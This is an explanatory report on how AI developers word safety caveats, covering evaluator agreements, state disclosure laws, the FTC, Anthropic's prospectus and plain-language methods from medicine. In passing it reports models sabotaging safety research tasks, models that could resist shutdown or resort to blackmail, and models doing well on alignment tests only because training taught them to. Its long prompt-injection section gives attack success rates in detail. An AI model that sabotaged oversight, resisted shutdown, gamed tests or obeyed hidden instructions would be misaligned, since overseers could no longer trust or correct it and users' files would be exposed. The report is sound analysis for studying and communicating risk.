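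In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

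Even completely independent reviewers would need agreed rules to check claims against, as accountants have when they check a company's books. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no such rules yet, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests only because training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that the evidence itself should be public so that researchers can work out what good standards would be. This conflicts directly with McCandlish's defence of the redactions. Even if Anthropic is right to keep its best evidence secret, doing so will make it harder to develop the standards that reviewers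 need.

### Reviews of the documents alone

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, reviewed the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but they didn't test the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google report results in similar ways. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with others and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details of such leaks.

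Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's card gave bad results too little emphasis. Anthropic reported in the card that the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to undermine safety research tasks. It also reported weaker resistance to hidden instructions and worse handling of self-harm. Simula's researchers considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows, because these results appeared "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

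Simula's own web summary has similar gaps. It doesn't give the starting rate behind "seven times," so the rise could have been from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. It also leaves out Anthropic's statement that new instructions on claude.ai had largely fixed the self-harm problem.

For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation. Three language models then judge whether each topic is detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority judgment. Safety tests and critical risks such as weapons and hacking carry 45% of the total weight. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

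The largest gaps were in documentation about deception, invented facts and child safety. Each topic was worth 4 points per model, and across all 50 models developers lost 74%, 62% and 58% of the points, respectively. Some of the models work mainly with images, so a test for deception may not make sense for all of them, and a few of the gaps are probably harmless. The system's search can also miss documents.

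Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section titles in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, including 97 for sections on how to use a model. Someone comparing the limitations of two models may therefore have trouble finding the right section.

The scores measure how completely a developer has described its model, not whether the description is true. They also depend heavily on which topics count. For example, Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best-documented companies, at around 80%, but it scored 14 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index for the same year.

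## What does the law require of public safety statements?

METR and the other reviewers could check only what companies agreed to show them. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required the largest developers to publish some of their findings. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of it, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar aims. All four cover what companies must publish but barely address how clearly they must write it.

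### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four things the company must summarise there:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
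- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, covering only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Much of what Anthropic publishes on its Transparency Hub therefore goes beyond these summaries. The law doesn't require a company to publish anything about how its model responds to people with eating disorders or how often the model misleads users.

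Under SB 53, the company can put its summaries inside a longer document, such as a system card. The summaries can be full of jargon, give no error ranges and combine every danger into one rating. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

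SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban should cover launch posts and interviews, because it isn't limited to formal reports. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework.

A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception to meet opponents' objections. Anthropic called a risk "low" in the June executive summary but "very low" in the detailed section. The exception would probably protect the summary, since the discrepancy looks like an honest mistake.

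Anthropic's August statement that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", is a harder case. It was the company's best guess, but it left out how close the private estimate was to two. A prosecutor would have to show that the omission misled people in a way that mattered. Faster research also isn't one of the dangers in the legal definition, so the case would probably have to be about Anthropic's framework.

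Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

Companies may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't have to tell readers whether their conclusions depended on the removed material, although METR does so in its redaction statements.

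### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four summaries, its ban, its good-faith exception and its redaction rule almost word for word. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new state office can consider additional publication requirements, so New York might be able to require plainer summaries without passing another law.

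Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same core provisions and also requires companies to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. This is the only rule in the three state laws about the form of the summaries. It is intended for software, but it could help readers indirectly. For example, someone could write a program that detects when a company changes a rating from "very low" to "low".

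Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act.

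The audit covers the part of the act that bans misleading statements, so an auditor could use that access to compare the public wording with the private evidence, as METR did for the August report. But the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and followed its framework, and doesn't have to decide whether a risk is "low". The company must then publish a redacted copy of the audit with a "high-level summary" of the findings. It can write that summary itself, so caveats can be lost at this step too.

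The EU's version is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

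The full report has much of what a good summary needs. The company has to consider four named dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But companies must publish a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and that version needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

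| | Plain language in public summaries? | Stated uncertainty? | Separate conclusion for each risk? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | No | Attorney General can sue |
| New York | No, but a state office may add publication rules | No | No | Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois | No, only machine-readable | No | No | Yearly audit from 2028; Attorney General can sue |
| EU Code | No | Not in the public version | Not in the public version | AI Office receives the full report |

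A company could go further by promising in its framework to state the main uncertainty about each danger. All three states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so this promise would be legally enforceable.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any business that deceives consumers. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and to affect their choices. Leaving something out can also count as deception. Accurate text further down doesn't necessarily make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline. A caveat on page 150 of a system card might therefore not correct a misleading launch post.

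The FTC judges a claim by what customers understand it to mean, so a company can't rely on its own private definition. If most customers take "safer than its predecessor" to mean that the product is less likely to harm them, the FTC could judge the claim by that meaning, even if Anthropic means only that the product scored better on tests.

The FTC used this power in 2024 against Evolv, which makes AI-powered security scanners. It accused Evolv of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons in schools. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. It would be harder to show that a company was wrong to call a catastrophic risk "low", because a catastrophe may not happen even if the risk is fairly high.

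In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company has deceived anyone, but investigators who obtain internal documents can compare what staff knew with what the companies told the public.

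### Anthropic's prospectus

US law requires plain English when a company describes its own risks in a prospectus, the document it must publish to sell shares to the public. Since 1998, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required plain English in the cover pages, the summary and the "risk factors", the things that could hurt the investment. The writer should use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, put complicated material in lists or tables, and avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. If the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, the company must also summarize them in no more than two pages.

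Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Reading them at an ordinary pace would take nearly five hours, and plain sentences don't help much at that length.

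Some of those sentences are blunt. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warnings that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail. It also quotes a warning that models helping to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

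Anthropic also admitted that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee it will identify the abilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. (An S-1 is the form that contains the prospectus.) It warned that its safeguards could be accidentally disabled, as had already happened when its weapons filters were off for contractors' chats for almost a year.

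In the prospectus passages that reporters quoted, Anthropic describes what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Its Transparency Hub gives conclusions about particular models, but the Sonnet 5.5 entry doesn't mention that the company thinks it could misjudge which abilities are dangerous. That caveat applies to every threshold decision on the Hub and would fit in one sentence at the top of the page.

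The prospectus is also for investors, which affects how Anthropic describes harm. Ortutay quotes a warning that models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures. Anthropic lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and harm to "our business". Extinction appears alongside ordinary commercial problems. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions the Pentagon and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive.

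thezvi read the filing closely and came away thinking that Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which the SEC's rule tells companies to avoid. He also noticed that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. Investors therefore have to worry both that this will go wrong and that it won't happen soon enough.

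On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended the filing to disclose that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress. It said it based this finding on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under its policy, either an observed or an expected doubling meets the threshold.

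This is a good caveat because it is in the same sentence as the conclusion, uses ordinary words, and tells readers what kind of evidence the company relied on. It is also more informative than the August report's "not yet by a factor of 2". But investors could easily take it to mean that current models are far below the threshold, even though Anthropic's own estimate for Mythos 5.2 was just below it and METR thought July's models might already have crossed it. Adding "although our latest measurements are close to the threshold" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

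### Does liability improve caveats?

People who buy newly issued shares can sue if the filing contains an important false statement or omission, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that this liability makes the filing's risk factors more credible than Anthropic's other warnings, because talking about existential risk had done the company little harm and had helped it look like the responsible developer.

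Research on company reports gives some support to the idea that the threat of lawsuits improves disclosure. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared US companies before and after the SEC began requiring annual reports to list risk factors in 2005. When disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Other companies caught up once it became compulsory.

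However, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that annual reports roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013 and became more repetitive and less specific. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all the growth. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that courts and the SEC were less likely to fault risk factors that were long and full of standard wording, so a lawyer protects the client by padding the list.

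Padding makes a disclosure less useful. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) found in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* that when companies described their risks in specific terms, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts could assess those risks better.

So liability seems good at getting companies to mention a danger but poor at getting them to indicate how much it matters. Anthropic's filing mostly fits this pattern. The sentence about the acceleration threshold is an exception, perhaps because whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its own policy is a yes-or-no question. A company can write for 93 pages that its models "could" cause harm, but it can't answer a yes-or-no question with "could". One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that a law requiring answers to precise questions would produce better caveats than a law with bigger fines.

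The new state laws put less pressure on companies than securities law does. They include the good-faith exception, and New York and Illinois expressly bar private individuals from suing under these acts. Companies therefore have less reason either to pad their reports or to make them complete.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the law could encourage developers to say nothing about catastrophic risk, since any statement might turn out to be misleading. SB 53 limits this in formal reports by requiring large developers to summarize the results of their assessments. But it doesn't require a chief executive to discuss extinction in an interview, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

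### Reports that only governments see

The three state laws require "a short and plain statement" only for critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The company sends this statement to state officials, and the laws exempt it from public-records requests. The public gets yearly reports with anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

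The public also doesn't see assessments of models that companies use only internally. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to outsiders. It sends the state a confidential summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. According to the California committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public. Legislators changed this while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' objections.

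This matters because the most capable models may never go on sale. Anthropic didn't intend to release Model 2, so these laws wouldn't have required a public transparency report about it. People know Model 2's test scores because Anthropic covered the model in its August risk report. A company that has already reported to the state could decide it no longer needs to tell the public.

Confidential reports let a company tell officials about a weakness that it couldn't safely publish, and California's legislators gave public safety as their reason for the secrecy. But the laws require only a summary in these reports too, so officials may also be reading a text that has lost its caveats. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law, in that the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge, but the public can't judge confidential reports because it isn't allowed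 to read them.

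## Which writing practices keep uncertainty visible?

None of these laws specifies how a company should word a caveat, so whoever writes the summary decides. The best-tested techniques come from medicine, where people have spent decades trying to explain uncertain trial results to patients. Researchers have tried hardly any of them on text about AI.

### Build the caveat into the claim

A caveat in a separate sentence from its claim gets dropped when somebody quotes or shortens the text. The Indian Express, for example, left out METR's caveat that its results covered only well-specified tasks.

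A writer can also word a claim so that it makes little sense without its limit. "Two of 2,800 attacks worked" includes the size of the test, which "the model resists attacks" leaves out. The past tense also helps, since "worked" describes a test and "works" sounds like a general truth. In the Transparency Hub's entry for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic wrote that when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, the model "almost never succeeded" at a hidden harmful task. Because the condition comes first, an editor would have to remove it on purpose.

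The evidence for this technique is indirect. It comes from following real findings through press releases and news stories, and nobody seems to have run a trial that changed only the position of a caveat.

### "Probably" and "may" in medical reviews

Cochrane, which reviews medical research, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. Many reviewers rate the certainty of their evidence with GRADE, a system with four levels from high to very low. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) matches each level to particular wording. A company could adapt the scheme to describe dangerous AI abilities, as in the last column.

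| Certainty | GRADE wording | Adapted to AI |
|---|---|---|
| High | Vitamin D reduces falls | The model can help an amateur make a known weapon |
| Moderate | Vitamin D probably reduces falls | The model can probably help |
| Low | Vitamin D may reduce falls | The model may be able to help |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of vitamin D on falls | It isn't clear from the tests whether the model can help |

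Writers describe the size of an effect separately from the strength of the evidence, using words such as "slightly" or "a large reduction", so they can report weak evidence of a large effect without confusing the two. On this scale, Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 "has" the lower-level weapons ability belongs in the top row, while the statement in the same card's detailed section that the model "may cross" the threshold belongs in the third.

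Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people whether they found the sentences acceptable. Some pointed out that "may" can be read as "may or may not". About half rejected sentences that used several qualifiers to describe a small, possible, unimportant effect, and the researchers dropped those. But 72% of the respondents were specialists in research methods and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews, so the survey is weak evidence of how patients understand the words.

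Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested different ways of describing uncertainty to the public. They ran two randomised trials, in the United States and Norway, and analysed answers from 995 adults. Everyone read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Some versions described the overall uncertainty in everyday language, some used GRADE wording and some didn't mention it. Half the versions also gave a margin of error. The correct reading was that the evidence is mixed and leaves us more unsure than sure.

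| Version of the summary | Correct, US | Correct, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No statement of uncertainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Everyday wording | 37% | 53% |
| Everyday wording and margin of error | 28% | 37% |

Everyday wording helped modestly when the researchers pooled data from the two countries, but the result for GRADE wording was inconclusive. Adding the margin of error to the everyday wording seems to have undone the benefit, because more readers were then too pessimistic, judging the evidence very unsure.

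The margin of error meant that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the chance of infection. Of the people who saw it, 73% misread it. It still helped a minority, since hardly anyone who didn't see it gave the right answer. A writer could try putting both ends of the range into words, as in "anything from slightly fewer infections to slightly more", though Holst and colleagues didn't test that.

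### Numbers beside words

Readers come much closer to the intended meaning of a risk word when a number appears beside it, as the experiments with climate and intelligence reports showed. For a catastrophic risk, the writer should also state the period and the outcome, for example "low (we think less than a 1 in 50 chance of a million deaths in the next ten years)". If the number is a judgement, like METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the writer should say so.

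The most striking results on presenting numbers come from the drug facts box, a table that Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed for drug advertisements. It shows how people in a trial fared with and without the drug, and lists the most common side effects. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) put spending on advertising drugs directly to US consumers at $4 billion a year, and noted that the advertisements typically leave out how well the drugs work.

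The designers tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009, with 231 and 219 adults aged 35 to 70, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* gives the results. In the first trial, people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. Of those who saw the boxes, 70% recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of those who got the standard information. In the second trial, 72% of people with the box correctly said how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Without the box, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

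The trials show that ordinary people can use numbers, but not that a table is the best way to present them, because the control groups saw no figures on how well the drugs worked and could only guess. The designers of the box also ran the trials. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a German guideline on health information found only two small randomised trials of fact boxes and made no clear recommendation. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review co-written by Woloshin, is more positive and recommends putting benefits and harms side by side.

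Counts show how thin the evidence is, even if they don't make findings easier to understand. "0.07% against 0.18%" looks like a solid difference, but "two against five" looks like it could easily have gone the other way. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports a trial with 245 people in which switching between percentages and frequencies ("10 in 100") made no significant difference to how well they understood the findings.

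Reporting the number of trials matters most when the result is zero. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on the model's browser agents had failed in all 129 test scenarios. When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 2.3%. In a similar test in September, attackers got through to Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios with the extra safeguards off and in none with them on.

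### Untested areas and expiry dates

People tend to assume that evidence is good unless somebody tells them otherwise. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which readers mistook weak evidence for strong evidence when the text didn't mention its quality. A summary that leaves out what the company didn't test therefore misleads readers even if it is accurate about everything else.

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several AI agents working together, and that outside evaluators rather than its own tests had caught some recent incidents. A plain-English version of the first limitation could be "We did little testing of the model on very long jobs or in teams of AI agents, so we know less about how it behaves in those situations."

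A report should also state what result would overturn its conclusion. In the Hub's entry for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says the model scored 55.8% on problems Anthropic's engineers had solved, and that the company would expect 85% from a model able to replace its research staff.

Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state "obsolescence criteria" in advance. These are the changes that would make a result out of date, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. Stating them takes only one sentence, for example "These results no longer apply if we change the model or its filters."

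### Logging what changed

Readers who compare two editions need to know whether the risk changed, the test changed or somebody fixed a mistake. Anthropic's autumn Hub entries handle this well for the misalignment rating. For example, the Sonnet 5.5 entry gives the old rating, the new one, the date of the change and the reason for it in a single sentence. But the word "very" disappeared from the weapons rating without any such sentence.

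Test scores also need a log entry when the test changes. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers using hidden instructions succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, after the security firm Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the new version. Comparing that with July's 2.0% would suggest the rate had halved, but on the new version it was about a fifth of Opus 5's. A log entry could read "Opus 5's figure rose because we changed the test, not the model."

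Anthropic did report a correction in the same card. Gray Swan had mislabelled earlier tests, listing models as answering without step-by-step reasoning when they were using it. With reasoning actually off, attacks on Opus 5 while it operated a computer succeeded 3.57% of the time, 20 times as often as with reasoning on.

### One result in three versions

A description of the attacks on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from the first section can combine several of these techniques. The automated attacker, built by Gray Swan, hid instructions in something the model would read. It had trained on the same 14 scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 per model. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five times against Opus 5 (0.18%).

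The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval doesn't work with so few successes, because the lower end for Fable 5.1 falls below zero. Wilson's formula avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 0.02% to 0.26% for Fable 5.1 and 0.08% to 0.42% for Opus 5. The ranges overlap a lot, which fits Anthropic's remark that the difference is indistinguishable from noise.

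Both ranges are too narrow, though, because the formula treats the 2,800 attempts as independent. Attempts at the same scenario resemble each other, just as asking 14 people the same question 200 times is not a poll of 2,800 people. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts at different scenarios) to 1 (identical). All five successes against Opus 5 came in a single scenario. Comparing the variation between scenarios with the variation within them gives a ρ of about 0.02, so the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 560 independent ones. The range for Opus 5 widens to roughly 0.03% to 1.0%. With the same ρ, the top of Fable 5.1's range would triple to about 0.8%. These wider ranges are also rough, because fourteen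 scenarios are too few to measure ρ well.

Counting scenarios reverses the order of the models. Attackers got through in two of the 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in one against Opus 5.

A launch post could turn all this into one sentence:

> Fable 5.1 stops 99.93% of hidden-instruction attacks, making it 2.5 times as secure as Opus 5.

The arithmetic is right and the sentence is badly misleading. It turns a difference of three attacks into a ranking and extends a test of 14 scenarios to every attack. A careful specialist might write this instead:

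An evaluation tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in graphical user interfaces against adaptive indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in content the model reads. Across 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07%, 95% confidence interval 0.02–0.26%) and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18%, 0.08–0.42%). These results don't establish a difference between the models. The intervals may also be too narrow because they don't account for clustering, the tendency of related attempts to have similar results. The test ran with extended thinking on, probes off and the classifier fallback active.

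That is accurate, and most people would give up at "adaptive". A version for the public could be:

> Attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page to hijack a model that is using a computer for you. In a test on 14 computer tasks, 2 of 2,800 attacks worked on Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 worked on Opus 5, too few successes to say which model is safer. Attacks on Fable 5.1 worked much more often when it was writing code, succeeding 9% of the time in one test and 57% in a tougher one. With our extra protections on, those rates were 2% and 13%.

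The last sentence, which contains the most important caveat, is missing from the Hub. Anthropic kept the counts and the remark about noise there, but gave only the result for operating a computer and put it under the heading "Agentic Coding". A programmer would naturally take 0.07% as the rate for coding. The rate in the comparable coding test was 9.26%, about 130 times as high, and higher than Opus 5's 2.68%.

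Anthropic attributes the coding result to its filters, which treated most of the coding requests as risky cybersecurity work and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. The attackers then fooled that model, but none of the attacks worked on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This explanation is useful to engineers, but the programmer's files are at risk whichever model answers.

With room for a table, a company could borrow from the drug facts box and show results with and without protection:

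| What Fable 5.1 was doing | Attacks that worked | With extra protections |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) |
| Browsing the web | 29 of 1,100 (2.64%) | 0 of 1,100 |
| Writing code | About 740 of 8,000 (9.26%) | About 160 of 8,000 (2.05%) |
| Writing code, tougher attacker | About 4,550 of 8,000 (56.87%) | About 1,020 of 8,000 (12.80%) |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. Anthropic also considers the tougher attacker unrealistically strong because it practised at length on the tasks in the test.

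### What caveats cost

The public version above is about five times as long as the misleading one, but readers may not mind. In *Facilitating evidence uptake*, researchers tested a summary of medical reviews on public health decision-makers in German-speaking countries. They dropped a planned four-page limit because several participants preferred more pages with a better structure. They also moved the key messages to the front page and added a glossary. However, professionals reading for work are probably more patient than the public.

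In both of Holst and colleagues' trials, readers also found the summary somewhat less helpful when it described the uncertainty in everyday language. In some versions, the share of readers who would wear or recommend glasses during a surge in infections fell by 14 to 21 percentage points. The drop was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but a company that wants people to use its product may see it as a reason to leave the caveat out.

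Writers under pressure to be readable may cut caveats without noticing. Since 2022, EU rules have required clinical trial sponsors to publish a summary for laypeople, normally within a year of the trial's end. The rules list ten things to include, such as side effects and overall results, but none directly covers how certain the results are. *4349 Survey of Regulatory Reforms to Address Comprehension of Clinical Trial Results* (Kirkland, Reyes and colleagues, 2020) reports a literature search that found only ten relevant publications on lay summaries and their regulation.

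*Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research* comes closest to an audit, though it covers health research summaries in general and not the EU's. The average score for reading ease was 39 on a scale where about 60 to 70 counts as plain English, and around a fifth of the summaries were "very difficult to read". The scale is the Flesch formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

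The Flesch Reading Ease formula measures only the length of words and sentences, and a higher score means easier text. "The risk is low but not negligible" scores 79, and "The risk is low" scores 118, so an editor who aimed only for a higher score would cut the caveat.

Writers can also make the opposite mistake of hedging so much that they tell the reader nothing. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* covers 4,360 summaries published between 1995 and 2019. Four in five had no conclusive message, and 53% contained no opinion on the treatment or an unclear one. Some of these summaries were right to be inconclusive, since many medical questions have no firm answer. But even when the evidence is weak, a writer can usually say which way it points, as in GRADE's phrase "may reduce".

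A hedge is probably too general if it could go into any company's summary of any model without changes, as "No test is perfect" could. "We tested only in English" is specific enough, because Polish speakers can learn from it that the model wasn't tested in their language.

### Choosing which caveats to keep

A writer can't keep every caveat, and the margin of error in the glasses study suggests that adding a second can crowd out the first. A workable rule is to write down what the reader will conclude or do after reading the sentence, then keep only the caveats that would change it. If more than two or three remain, the claim is probably too strong, and it is better to weaken it than to add another caveat. For example, "Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5" would need a paragraph of qualifications, so a writer could instead say "Too few attacks worked to say which is safer," which needs almost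 none.

Under this rule, the public summary keeps the coding result because it would change what a programmer does. It leaves out the confidence intervals, since "too few to say" leads readers to the same conclusion. It can also leave out the much higher rate for Opus 5 with reasoning off, but that rate belongs in a version for developers, who can choose that setting. The writer has to apply the rule to both good and bad news, so that it doesn't become an excuse to cut embarrassing results.

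Some evidence suggests that selecting facts this way works. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* reports a trial in which 311 women read about an abortion drug. One text contained only the facts that mattered for deciding whether and how to use it. Readers of that text averaged 6.34 on a comprehension test, compared with 5.40 for the US drug regulator's text and 5.50 for a vendor's. They found it about as readable as the regulator's text, so the gain probably came from the choice of facts rather than simpler prose. They also rated the scientific evidence for the drug more highly, so leaving out less important details didn't make them suspicious.

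### Trying the text on readers

Writers are poor judges of whether readers will understand a caveat, because they already know what it means. Testing a draft on a few readers before publication finds the common misunderstandings. If 30% of readers would misread a sentence, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten test readers will misread it.

Reader tests have to check what people understood, not whether they liked the text. Holst and colleagues tried their summaries on ten people over several rounds, asking for impressions and comments on content, format and language. They revised the text after each round, but most people in the trials still misread the margin of error.

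A company could show the Fable 5.1 summary to ten people who don't work in technology and ask them two questions. The first is "Which of the two models is safer against hidden instructions when it operates a computer?" The second is "Would you expect attacks to work more often or less often when Fable 5.1 writes code?" Anyone who answers "Fable 5.1" to the first or "less often" to the second has missed a caveat, and the writer should revise the summary before asking another ten people.
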